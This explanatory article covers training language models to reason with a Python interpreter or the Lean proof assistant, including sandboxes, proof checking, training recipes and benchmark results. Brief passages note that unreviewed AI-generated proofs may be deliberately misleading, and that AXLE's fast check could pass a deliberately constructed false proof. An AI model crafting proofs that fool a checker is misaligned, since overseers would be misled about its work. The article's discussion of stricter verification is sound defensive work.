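# Training language models to reason with a code interpreter or proof assistant

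## What it means to check reasoning with an outside program

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It does better on hard questions when it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. These steps can contain mistakes, and an early mistake can make the final answer wrong even though the text reads just as smoothly as a correct solution.

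One remedy is to give part of the work to a program that follows fixed rules. The model writes some code or a piece of formal proof and stops. An outside program runs the code or checks the proof, the result goes into the text, and the model continues from there. Researchers call this tool-integrated reasoning, as opposed to text-only reasoning, in which the model calls no outside program. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the problem, the model's text, its tool calls and their outputs, and the answer. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where final answers are easy to check.

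### The interpreter and the proof assistant

A code interpreter runs source code, usually Python, and returns whatever the code prints, or an error message if the code fails. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, gave three reasons to use one: language models miscalculate, especially with large numbers; they cannot solve complicated equations; and they are very inefficient at repeating a step many times. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting fifty right in a row, while a Python loop does all fifty in a couple of lines. Models calculate better now than they did in 2022, but Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, still list arithmetic errors in the text among the weaknesses of current systems.

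A proof assistant checks whether a proof written in a formal language follows from stated axioms and rules. Most work with language models uses Lean, a proof assistant and programming language that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to Lean's tutorial, every inference and every step of a calculation must be justified by earlier definitions and theorems, down to the axioms. The user begins with a formal statement, which is a claim written in Lean's language with every symbol exactly defined. Proving a large theorem usually involves first proving smaller results, called lemmas. Mathlib, the largest collection of human-written Lean proofs, contains many lemmas.

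Most people write Lean proofs as a series of tactics, which are commands that each carry out one step. Lean builds the full proof from them. An example in Lean's *Tactics* chapter starts from two known facts, p and q, and sets out to prove "p and q and p", which Lean displays as a goal. The tactic `apply And.intro` splits this goal into two smaller ones, "p" and "q and p". The tactic `exact hp`, where `hp` is the name of the known fact p, closes the first. Another split and two more `exact` commands finish the proof. The tactic `sorry` closes any goal but leaves a warning, so people can use it to put off a difficult step.

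Some tactics are long search programs, and long programs have bugs. Lean's kernel, a small core program that only checks finished proofs, protects against these bugs. Every tactic produces a proof in a minimal language, which the kernel then checks. The Lean reference manual explains that bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the whole system. The kernel is also small enough that outsiders can write their own version and recheck the same proofs, which the online guide *What is the kernel?* cites as an advantage of the design.

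### What each result certifies

Running code in Python shows what that code produces, and a proof accepted by Lean shows that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Neither result shows that the code or the statement matches the original question.

An old formula from number theory makes this concrete. Put n = 0, 1, 2, 3 into n² + n + 41 and the results are 41, 43, 47 and 53, all of them prime. Euler remarked on the pattern in a letter to Johann Bernoulli III, and Heffernan, Lord and MacHale (2024), in *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited*, tabulate the whole run: forty different primes, ending with 1601 at n = 39. Suppose a model has to decide whether the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 upwards, and it tests the first forty cases with a line of Python:

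`all(isprime(n**2 + n + 41) for n in range(40))`

In Python, `range(40)` runs from 0 to 39, so the interpreter correctly returns `True`. But if the model then writes that the formula always gives primes, that claim is false, because at n = 40 the value is 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41². With `range(41)`, the same line returns `False`.

One more case would have been enough here, but another false pattern may hold for the first million cases. Spot checks don't help much either. Heffernan and colleagues show that the formula fails at only 14 of the 61 values of n from 40 to 100, so a random test in that range would support the false claim about three times in four. An algebraic argument settles the matter. If n = 41k, for any positive whole number k, the formula becomes 41(41k² + k + 1), which is never prime. Harvey Mudd College's *Formula for Primes?* gives the general result that no non-constant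 polynomial with integer coefficients produces a prime at every natural number.

In Lean the general claim would read roughly `∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)`, where the first part means "for every natural number n". Checking forty cases does not prove it, because a goal covering all the other values stays open. The claim is false, so no valid proof can close that goal. Lean will accept a proof of the claim restricted to n below 40, and it will also accept a proof that the general claim is false, with n = 40 as the counterexample. The user learns less from a failed proof than from a disproof, since many attempts to prove true statements also fail.

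A proof that passes Lean's checks can still fail to answer the original question. If a model proves a restricted statement and presents it as the answer to the general question, Lean's kernel will correctly accept the proof, because it is valid. Lean's guidance on validating proofs tells users to separate whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Translating ordinary mathematical language into formal statements is hard enough to be a research problem of its own.

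Even the narrower guarantee has conditions. Lean's editor marks a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, even if the theorem relies on an earlier one that ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom the proof depends on, which for an ordinary complete proof should be no more than three standard ones. Lean's developers recommend a stricter check for proofs that might be deliberate attempts to mislead, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. A trusted person writes the statement separately, then a tool named comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, checks that it proves that exact statement, and runs it through the kernel, an independent checker or both. One still has to trust Lean's logic, the checking software and the person who wrote the statement. A Python result has no comparable guarantee, since a mistake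 in the code can produce a wrong number without warning.

### Where the checker sits

Supervised fine-tuning is one of two kinds of training that matter here. Developers adjust the model's parameters to make it more likely to write the same tokens as a set of example solutions, so the choice of examples largely determines what it learns.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own solutions to problems. A scoring rule gives each solution a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Training then makes the higher-scoring solutions more likely.

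An outside program can filter finished answers. For example, the model writes a hundred candidate proofs, Lean checks them all, and the user keeps those that pass. The model gets no information from this. The program can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Its results then change how the model writes in future, but the model still doesn't see them while it works on a problem. Or the model can read the program's output partway through its reasoning and act on it, such as by using a number it needs or fixing an error.

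The checker can help the model fix an attempt in progress only if the model reads the checker's output. In the prime formula example, a filter would discard a bad proof of the general claim, and a reward would make such proofs rarer. A model that reads Python's output could test n = 40, see `False` and drop the claim before answering. This arrangement is called tool-integrated reasoning, and developers often combine it with the others. The model reads the interpreter's output as it works, then receives a reward for its final answer.

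A program's output may contribute little to a model's reasoning even when the model reads it. Hwang and colleagues describe models that complete a derivation in words and then run code only to confirm the answer, so the interpreter contributes no new computation. In a worse failure they describe, the model makes an arithmetic mistake in its text and copies the wrong number into its code as a fixed value. The interpreter cannot detect the mistake, which carries through to the final answer.

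### A short history, 2022 to 2025

The idea began with prompting, which does not change the model's parameters. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few worked examples whose solutions were Python programs, and then a new question. The model wrote a program, Python ran it once, and the output was the answer. With OpenAI's Codex model, this solved 72.0% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, against 65.6% for a chain of thought in words. The researchers then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The programs still got about 61% right, while the chain of thought fell to about 23%. In 16 of 25 cases examined, the written reasoning was nearly identical for the small and the large numbers, which suggests that the errors came from arithmetic rather than from misunderstanding the questions.

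In PAL, the model never received its program's output. Gao and colleagues noted that they could have run the code piece by piece and fed the results back to the model, but they chose not to for simplicity. Chen and colleagues introduced a similar method, Program of Thoughts, in the same month. It outperformed chain of thought by an average of about 12 percentage points on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. For one of those sets, they did feed the program's result back to the model. In their example, a program computes that two trains will meet after 2.05 hours, and the model uses that figure to work out the time of day.

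*ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) trained models to alternate text, program and output for up to three rounds. Existing datasets had solutions in words or in code but none that interleaved the two with program output, so the researchers had GPT-4 write them, discarded those with wrong answers or tool errors, and fine-tuned open models on the remaining 16,000. They then generated more solutions with the fine-tuned models, used a larger model to correct some of the failed ones from partway through, and trained again on the enlarged set. The 7-billion-parameter version that started from a code model reached 44.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 40.2% without the additional solutions. Reasoning in words also helped, since a version that wrote only programs reached 36.8%.

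The standard method in Lean was to give a model the current state of a proof, meaning the known facts and the open goals, and train it to predict the next tactic. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had the model write a thought in ordinary language before each tactic. Formal proofs do not record such thoughts, so GPT-4 wrote about 52,000 of them after being shown the correct tactic. In two further rounds, the model attempted theorems and the researchers trained it on the proofs that Lean accepted. They tested it on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal competition-style problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The score was 29.5% without thoughts, 32.8% with them, and 34.8% after the two rounds.

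Lean-STaR is close to tool-integrated reasoning, since Lean computes each new proof state and the model reads it. But the model reads only that state, not its earlier thoughts, so it has no record of a plan to reconsider. When it proposes an illegal tactic, the system drops the tactic and samples another from the same state, with no error message. A model that reads Lean's feedback inside one long chain of thought has its original plan, the failed attempt and the error message in the same text, so it can work out that the lemma it was aiming for is false or too hard and try a different route.

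In 2025 the emphasis moved from imitation to reinforcement learning. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) started from base models, without first fine-tuning them on example solutions. They prompted the models to mix reasoning with Python and inserted the interpreter's output, including error messages, into the text. The reward in the main experiments depended only on the final answer, but the share of responses containing code still rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps. In one example from late in training, the model's program crashed with a type error, and the model identified the problem, rewrote the code and reached the right answer. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, 14 points higher than a model trained with reinforcement learning but without the tool. The exam has only 30 questions, so the gap is about four questions.

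Most later systems have brought back a stage of imitation. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) follows a recipe that has become common. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model the format of working with an interpreter over several turns, and then the model is trained by reinforcement learning with a real interpreter attached.

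## How a program runs in the middle of the model's text

Tool-integrated reasoning needs software around the model that notices when the text contains a call and handles it. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, describe a typical cycle:

1. The model reasons in words, then writes an opening marker, some Python code and a closing marker.
2. When the closing marker appears, the software pauses the model and sends the code to a sandbox.
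3. The sandbox runs the code and returns whatever it printed, or an error message.
4. The software inserts this output into the text between another pair of markers.
5. The model continues from there. It either writes more code, which starts the cycle again, or gives its final answer.

A sandbox is a computing environment with no access to the rest of the machine it runs on. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual sandbox as a virtual computer inside a container, which keeps any faulty code the model writes from harming the host machine.

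The markers differ between systems. In *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes each call in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with the tool's name and the code in separate fields. If the JSON is malformed, the model gets an error message. In *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026), code runs only if both markers are present, so a model that omits the closing marker gets no output.

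While the program runs, Feng and colleagues keep the stored computations for the model's earlier text in memory, so the model only has to process the program's output when it resumes.

Hwang and colleagues write the whole trajectory as

τ = (q, t₁, c₁, o₁, …, t_N, c_N, o_N, a)

Here q is the problem, t₁ is the text the model writes before its first call, c₁ is the code in that call and o₁ is the output. N is the number of calls, and a is the final answer. The model writes the text, the code and the final answer. The interpreter produces the outputs, so many developers exclude them from the training objective.

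Shang and colleagues give an example with N = 2. In the problem, p is the smallest prime whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some positive whole number n, and the task is to find the smallest such n for that p. In t₁ the model restates the problem and writes that it will search by program. The program c₁ prints `(17, 110)`, which is o₁. In t₂ the model writes that it will double-check the result. The program c₂ then tests whether 17² = 289 divides 110⁴ + 1, and o₂ is `True`. The answer a is 110.

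Each part of the trajectory can depend only on what comes before it. The model can correct a mistake in c₁ by writing a better c₂, but the faulty code and its error message stay in the text.

### Interpreter state, time limits and long output

Systems differ in whether they keep variables from one call to the next. The system in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) does, so a model that has built a long list of primes can reuse it two calls later, or inspect it when a result looks wrong. Hwang and colleagues instead start a fresh Python process for every call. In the prompt, they warn the model that nothing carries over and tell it to import its libraries again and copy any numbers it needs from earlier outputs.

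That copying uses tokens, and the model may get a number wrong while doing it. However, a fresh process cannot contain variables left over from an abandoned attempt, and it can run on any idle machine. A persistent session has to stay open while the model writes its next thought, which may take much longer than running the code.

Sandboxes also restrict what the code can do. *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) blocks network access and allows only Python's standard library, because other packages might differ between machines. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* installs scientific packages, including SymPy for exact algebra, and limits each call to 30 seconds and 1 GB of memory.

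When a call produces no result, the model needs feedback that shows why. Shang and colleagues distinguish four responses: printed output, a successful run that printed nothing, an error and a timeout. If a program computes the right number but never prints it, the mistake is easy to fix once the feedback identifies it. A timeout is harder to interpret because the code may contain an infinite loop or be a correct search that needs more time.

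All of this text must fit in the context window, the fixed number of tokens that a model can take in at once. Hwang and colleagues trained with a window of 16,000 tokens and at most 20 calls, then raised the limits to 32,000 tokens and 40 calls. Under both settings, a model that used every call would have about 800 tokens per cycle for its thought, code and output together.

A loop that prints 10,000 numbers would overflow the smaller window on its own, so a system needs a way to cut long output. But cutting can easily remove the useful part. A Python error report lists the places in the code that led to the error, then gives the error's type on the last line, so keeping only the beginning would remove the most useful line. *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these reports also contain irrelevant file paths. Models can write programs that limit their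 own output. In one transcript from Hwang and colleagues, a program finds 30 missing values and prints only the first ten.

The cap on calls stops a model from retrying forever, but a model that wastes its calls on broken code may run out before it reaches an answer.

### What Lean returns

The same cycle works with Lean, except that the model writes a proof instead of Python code. Lean's response is more structured than a printed number. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) presents software that runs Lean for model training. For each script, the software returns Lean's errors and warnings, the time taken and, on request, the goals before and after every tactic.

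If Lean reports no errors or warnings, the proof has compiled. Lean reports an error with its location and a short description. If a proof is unfinished, Lean can show the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. In an example from Dos Santos and colleagues, the goal is to prove that a·b·c is not zero, given a fact `h` that a·b·c = 1. The tactic `rw [h]` replaces the product with 1, so the goal becomes `1 ≠ 0`. The tactic `norm_num`, which evaluates numerical expressions, then proves it.

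`sorry` leaves only a warning, which is useful while a model is still working on a proof. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) takes a Lean file with several gaps and gets back one goal for each `sorry`, which shows what is left to prove. When the proof is finished, however, the software has to treat the warning as a failure. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides two separate tools. One compiles a file and lists the messages. The other also takes the required statement from a separate file and rejects proofs that contain `sorry`, use non-standard axioms or prove a different statement.

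Lean can also run out of time before it determines whether a proof is valid. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) reran a set of timed-out proofs with a longer time limit. Of the proofs that Lean then finished checking, 58.1% were valid. Training that scores every timeout as a failure will therefore penalize some correct proofs.

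### The same sum in Python and in Lean

Suppose the problem is to calculate 11⁵ − 5·11⁴ + 10·11³ − 10·11² + 5·11 − 1. In Python, the model writes

`print(11**5 - 5*11**4 + 10*11**3 - 10*11**2 + 5*11 - 1)`

and the interpreter prints `100000`. A person might notice that the expression is (11 − 1)⁵ multiplied out, but the interpreter just does the arithmetic.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, use the same sum in a prompt that explains to a model how to call Lean. With Mathlib loaded, a one-word proof is enough:

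```lean
theorem sum_value :
    11^5 - 5*11^4 + 10*11^3    -- running total: 101156
      - 10*11^2 + 5*11 - 1 = 100000 := by
  norm_num
```

Lean accepts this, but `norm_num` would fail if the right-hand side were 100001. Python computes the number, whereas the model has to write 100000 into the theorem before Lean can check it, which is one reason to give a model both tools.

The Lean version can also give an unexpected result, because the theorem doesn't specify the number type and Lean defaults to natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero (3 − 5 is 0). Here the running total never drops below zero, so the result is the ordinary one. But if the sum began with 5·11 − 5·11⁴ and then added the other terms, Lean would evaluate that difference as 0, and the total would be 173,150.

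Milikic and colleagues print a failed proof that seems to have a similar problem. The proof is meant to show that a real number x equals 5, given that 3/2/3 = x/10. It first proves that 3/2/3 = 1/2, using `norm_num`, and then tries to substitute this into the given equation. Lean reports that it cannot find 3/2/3 there, although the same text appears in the equation. This is probably because the new line mentions no real number, so Lean treats its numbers as natural numbers, for which division rounds down and both sides are 0. The line is true, but its 3/2/3 is not the real-number expression in the equation. The error message correctly shows the model where the proof fails but gives it very little help in finding the cause.

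### A failed proof and its repair

A transcript from Ji and colleagues shows a more helpful error. The theorem states that an irrational number x times a non-zero rational number y is irrational. The known fact `h` says that y is not zero. The model's first proof gives the name `hx` to the assumption that x is irrational, and continues with

`have hy : (y : ℝ) ≠ 0 := by exact_mod_cast h`

This line restates `h` for y viewed as a real number. The proof then applies `Irrational.mul_rat`, a theorem in Mathlib, to `hx` and `hy`.

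Lean reports an "application type mismatch" at line 24, along with the argument at fault, its type and the type Lean expected. The Mathlib theorem requires the fact that the rational number y is not zero, whereas `hy` is a fact about the corresponding real number. Most mathematicians would treat the two as the same, but Lean does not.

In its second attempt the model changes that line to

`have hy : y ≠ 0 := h`

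and the proof compiles. In the text between the attempts, the model explains the error correctly but proposes to convert `hy` back with `exact_mod_cast`. The code it then writes does something simpler and reuses `h`. Lean checked the code, and had no way to check the explanation.

### Checking by tactic, by lemma or by whole proof

The model wrote out the entire theorem again to change that one line. This matters much more for a proof of five hundred lines than for one of five. Developers can reduce the waste by having Lean check smaller pieces. The table uses a hypothetical proof with 60 tactics, divided into six lemmas and a main theorem.

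| Piece sent to Lean | Calls if nothing fails | Text rewritten after an error | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tactic | 60 | That tactic | The exact goals after every step |
| One lemma | 7 | That lemma | Errors within a small piece that has its own clear goal |
| Whole proof | 1 | The whole proof | Errors from anywhere in the proof, all at the end |

Checking each tactic gives the most precise feedback. In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues, 2025), Lean accepts or rejects every tactic and returns the number of remaining goals. This number is only a rough guide to progress, because a good step can increase it. For example, a proof by induction replaces one goal with two.

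When a model writes a whole proof at once, it has to predict the goals that remain after each tactic, and one wrong prediction can break the rest of the proof. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) cut the proof at the first error, add Lean's current goals as a comment, and have the model continue from there. The model can then use the actual goals at that point, and it rewrites only the rest of the proof.

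ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) writes proofs one lemma at a time and stores each lemma that compiles so the model can reuse it. The developers argue that tactic-by-tactic systems call Lean too often and whole-proof systems too rarely. They allow at most 28 tool calls in a window of 64,000 tokens, and checking one tactic per call would use those up long before the end of the imaginary proof above. The system does well on hard benchmarks, but its model and training data also differ from its rivals', so we can't tell from its scores how much the choice of lemmas contributed. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but it may only become clear at the end that the lemma does not help prove the main theorem.

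### Running thousands of attempts at once

In reinforcement learning, a model may write a thousand or more attempts before each update. The GPUs that run the model can then sit idle while ordinary processors execute code and check proofs.

For Python, the main difficulty is the number of calls. Shang and colleagues report that a single training batch can trigger tens of thousands at the same time. Their service handles 45,000 concurrent calls and returns results in 0.3 seconds on average. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) places the interpreter in a separate network service, so a crash there does not stop training. Feng and colleagues use a pool of workers that each take a new job when free, so one slow program does not delay the others.

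Environments that keep files and processes between calls are harder to manage. *Sandman* (2026) describes Amazon's service for creating them and some ways it can fail. A burst of requests can overload the network setup even when processors are free. Starting environments in advance shortens the wait but ties up resources before they are needed. If a training job cancels a request, the environment may start anyway, so the service has to find it and clean it up.

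Much of the time needed to check a proof in Lean goes into loading Mathlib. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that keeping the library in memory saves about 10 seconds per check. Dos Santos and colleagues also keep it loaded, using a pool of Lean processes. On 64 processor cores, they checked 9,419 proofs in just under 8 minutes, or about 20 per second. The checks took 15 and a half minutes without the preloaded library, and almost 43 minutes with it on 8 cores.

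If attempts share a process, one could leave something behind that affects the next. AXLE, the service that Xin, Schneidman and colleagues built, runs every request in its own isolated process but keeps Mathlib loaded. They compared three methods on the same 5,000 proofs, using an 8-core machine. AXLE checked 2.09 proofs per second, compared with 2.13 for the Kimina server and 1.03 when a new Lean process was started for each proof. All three methods gave the same result on every proof, so in this test isolation reduced speed by about 2%.

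Stricter checking can take far longer. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for possibly misleading proofs, took a median of 95.7 seconds on requests from AXLE's users, while AXLE's strict check took 0.97 seconds. The two agreed in all 938 cases where comparator finished within ten minutes. AXLE saves time by not checking that everything loaded into Lean went through the kernel in the normal way, and Xin, Schneidman and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately construct a false proof that passes AXLE's check.

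Checking speed depends heavily on the proofs being checked. Milikic and colleagues also used 64 Lean workers with the library kept in memory, but they needed about 420 seconds to score 1,024 attempts from a model in training, or roughly 2.4 per second. Scoring took up 40% of each training step. The software is probably not the cause, because the Kimina server was about as fast as their system when they ran it on 10,000 proofs of their own. The Kimina benchmark contained only complete, valid proofs, whereas a model in training also produces attempts that run until the time limit.

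To avoid waiting for every Lean verdict, they trained language models to predict the verdicts, and these models were right on 87.8% of a large test set. Lean and the predictors start on each batch together. When the predictors finish, after about 90 seconds, the system keeps the verdicts that Lean has already returned and uses predictions for the rest. This made training steps about 31% shorter. After one pass through the training problems, the resulting model proved 62.2% of miniF2F theorems on a single attempt, compared with 62.4% for a model trained on Lean's verdicts alone. Limiting Lean to 13 seconds per proof instead made scoring equally fast but produced a weaker model.

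## Supervised training on examples with tool output

Language models learn mostly from published text, which rarely shows a writer running a program, reading the result and changing approach. Textbooks print the finished calculation. Similarly, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* that Lean libraries keep the final proofs and omit the failed attempts.

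A model can therefore be good at both mathematics and Python without knowing how to combine them, and giving it an interpreter may even lower its accuracy. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* tested two Qwen3 "thinking" models, already trained to write long chains of thought, on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard competition problems. With Python available, the 4-billion-parameter model called it an average of 0.07 times per attempt, and the 30-billion-parameter model almost never did. Accuracy still fell, from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger.

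Most developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning on example trajectories that contain tool calls and their outputs, a stage called a cold start. These examples are hard to obtain.

### Toolformer's filter

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) added tool calls to ordinary text. A language model proposed calls at various points, software executed them, and a filter kept a call only if its result made the following text easier to predict.

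Suppose the text is x₁, …, xₙ and the proposed call comes just before token i. The model's loss on the rest of the text, given some extra information z, is

L(z) = − Σ w_{j−i} log p(x_j | z, x₁, …, x_{j−1}), summed over j from i to n

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and the weights w are largest just after the call. A lower loss means a better prediction. If c is the call and r is its result, the filter keeps the call when

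min(L(nothing), L(c)) − L(c, r) ≥ τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. The comparison with L(c) is there because the wording of a call can give away the answer. The result itself has to help.

For example, a proposed call might divide 400 by 1,400 just before "29" in the sentence "400 of the 1,400 candidates passed, or 29%". For simplicity, this example puts all the weight on the token "29". Suppose the model gives that token a probability of 0.05 with no extra information, 0.06 with the call in context, and 0.80 with both the call and its result, 0.29. The losses are 3.00, 2.81 and 0.22, so the result lowers the loss by 2.59 compared with the call alone. A call that looked up today's date would leave the loss almost unchanged, and the filter would discard it.

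This method doesn't require a stronger model or problems with known answers. But the writer never saw the tool's output, so the text can't include a result that proves the writer wrong or leads to another calculation. Training a model to reason with a tool requires examples in which the output affects what comes next.

### Hints in the middle of a chain of thought

In *START*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of prompt to get two models that write long chains of thought, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, to call Python while they reasoned. None of the prompts worked, but interrupting the models with a hint did. The software stops the model after a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often signals doubt, and inserts a hint like "maybe using Python here is a good idea", followed by the marker that opens a code block. The model then writes the code and continues from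 the interpreter's output. For programming problems, the hint includes a template for testing a draft solution on the sample cases.

The researchers started with 40,000 mathematics problems and 10,000 programming problems. They first selected problems that QwQ-32B-Preview failed without tools but solved with hints, and removed repetitive responses. This left about 10,000 mathematics examples and 2,000 programming examples. A model fine-tuned on these examples learned to call Python without hints. It then attempted every problem 16 times, and the researchers kept at most one response per problem to train the final model.

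That model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, up from 50.0% for QwQ-32B-Preview. As a control, Li, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on its own correct text-only solutions to the same problems, and it scored 53.3%. Extra practice therefore explains little of the gain. But the control had no interpreter during the test, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning to use Python and how much from having access to it. A more informative comparison is with QwQ-32B-Preview when hints were inserted three times at the end of its reasoning, which raised its score to 60.0% without any training. The trained model got two more of the 30 questions right.

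START's data was not public, so *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) rebuilt it with smaller models. Ten attempts at each training question produced 11,360 examples in which a model used the tool and reached the right answer.

Several members of the START team then examined how the models used Python after a hint. Their paper, *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (CoRT; Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), describes two wasteful habits. DeepSeek-R1 often worked through a long calculation in words before running any code, and it often recalculated by hand a number that Python had just returned. The researchers inserted a suggestion to use Python when the model began a tedious calculation, and the sentence "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations" when it began to recheck a result.

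That second hint could be dangerous because the code may be wrong. The researchers say they discouraged the model only from rechecking arithmetic, not from checking the logic of its code.

Other language models could not place the hints precisely enough, so the researchers placed them by hand in solutions to 30 problems. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on these, had it attempt 820 more problems, and discarded attempts that were wrong or showed either habit. The final set had 830 examples. A model trained on it averaged 81.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 77.5% for the starting model. Another model, trained on 800 examples with only a general hint at the start, averaged 81.8%, so the careful placement did not improve accuracy. However, the model trained with carefully placed hints used 40–50% fewer tokens on the 2024 AIME. About half of its code calculated something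 new, compared with about a third for the other model, which mostly used Python to confirm what it had already worked out.

### Examples from a stronger model

A stronger model can also write whole trajectories for a weaker one to imitate, which is called distillation. ToRA was an early case, using solutions written by GPT-4. Hwang and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-27B three examples of the format they wanted, sampled one trajectory per problem, and kept 12,200. Each had to reach the right answer, contain at least three code blocks that all ran without error, and use less than half of its tokens on the opening plan.

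Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, started from long text-only solutions. They had DeepSeek-V3 replace the heavy calculations with code and a guess at what the code would print. Then they ran the code and replaced the guess with the real output. If the surrounding text no longer made sense, they removed the example or turned it back into plain text. They kept 302,000 examples and added 14,000 in which DeepSeek-V3 diagnosed and repaired a program that had crashed.

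They also measured what each round of cleaning contributed by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 examples and testing it on the 2024 AIME. With uncleaned examples, the model scored 35.3%. Fixing the format raised this to 47.4%, removing code that would not run raised it to 52.8%, using real outputs raised it to 56.3%, and the repaired crashes raised it to 58.6%. Text-only examples gave 57.1%, so the uncleaned tool examples were much worse than none, and most of the gain from cleaning only closed that gap.

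It is less clear whether Python examples need to include failures. Hwang and colleagues removed every trajectory with an error, yet after supervised training their 4-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 42.9% of attempts that began with a crash.

### Broken Lean proofs and their repairs

Models trained to write whole Lean proofs seem especially to need examples of failure. In *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, an Amazon study, Gupta, Limperg and Ghai (2025) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had learned mainly from proofs written in one go. The model solved many problems on its first attempt, but after an error message it often wrote incoherent text instead of Lean.

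Wang and colleagues made their examples by damaging 39,492 valid proofs in four ways: they replaced a theorem's name with that of a related theorem, swapped up to three tactics for similar ones, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite a deleted line, or had it rewrite everything after a certain line. They kept only the versions that Lean rejected, which gave them 260,125 broken proofs, of which 59.5% had a swapped theorem. Each example contains the broken proof, Lean's error message and the goal where the error occurred. The model has to write an explanation of the error, a suggested fix and the working proof.

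They had first tried to collect more natural failures. When one prover failed and another took over, the second usually wrote a new proof from scratch, so the result was not an example of repair. When they asked a language model to introduce an interesting error, it kept making the same few superficial changes.

They fine-tuned three models and gave each one attempt at 1,835 broken proofs of theorems that were not in the training data. Qwen3-4B, a general model with almost no ability in Lean, went from 1.1% repaired to 27.4%. Two specialized provers with 8 billion parameters also improved, Kimina from 11.1% to 31.9% and Goedel from 15.5% to 34.6%. An untrained Goedel model four times as large repaired 26.8%. The gains depended heavily on the kind of damage, as Goedel's results show:

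| Damage to the proof | Test proofs | Repaired before training | Repaired after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem swapped | 1,093 | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| Tactics swapped | 398 | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| One line rewritten | 200 | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Rest of proof rewritten | 144 | 19.4% | 20.8% |

The swaps are mechanical, while the rewritten lines are mistakes a language model made when trying to complete a proof. Goedel improved substantially only on the swaps, so it may have learned to spot substituted names more than to diagnose errors in general. A prover's own errors are probably more like those in the bottom half of the table. Qwen3-4B improved clearly on all four kinds of error, but it started close to zero.

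Qwen3-4B repaired 27.4% of the proofs with the explanations and 31.2% without them. But the explanations were useful to another model, DeepSeek, which repaired 29% of the proofs when it read the trained model's explanations and 4% when it read the untrained model's.

### Proving a theorem over several turns

Gupta and colleagues trained a model to build a proof over several rounds with Lean, a broader skill than repairing one broken proof in one attempt. They began with about 120,000 correct proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. About 75,000 of these contained several intermediate lemmas, and the researchers turned each of those proofs into a sequence of steps. The first step is a sketch, which proves the main theorem using lemmas not yet proved, each marked `sorry`. Later steps prove a few lemmas at a time. Qwen3-235B then wrote the reasoning connecting each step to the next.

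They added about 27,000 examples of error correction:

- 13,000 pair a failed proof by the Goedel model with a correct proof of the same theorem.
- 2,000 begin with a faulty sketch and continue with a correct one.
- 12,000 contain tactics that Qwen3-235B deliberately corrupted, with Lean confirming the error.

In one transcript, the trained model has to prove that y = 10, given that the square root of 19 + 3y is 7. It first writes a sketch with three lemmas: 19 + 3y = 49, 3y = 30 and y = 10. Lean accepts the sketch and reports three open goals. The model fills them in, but for the first it cites `Real.sqrt_sq_eq_iff`, and Lean reports that no such theorem exists. The model replaces it with `Real.sq_sqrt` and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

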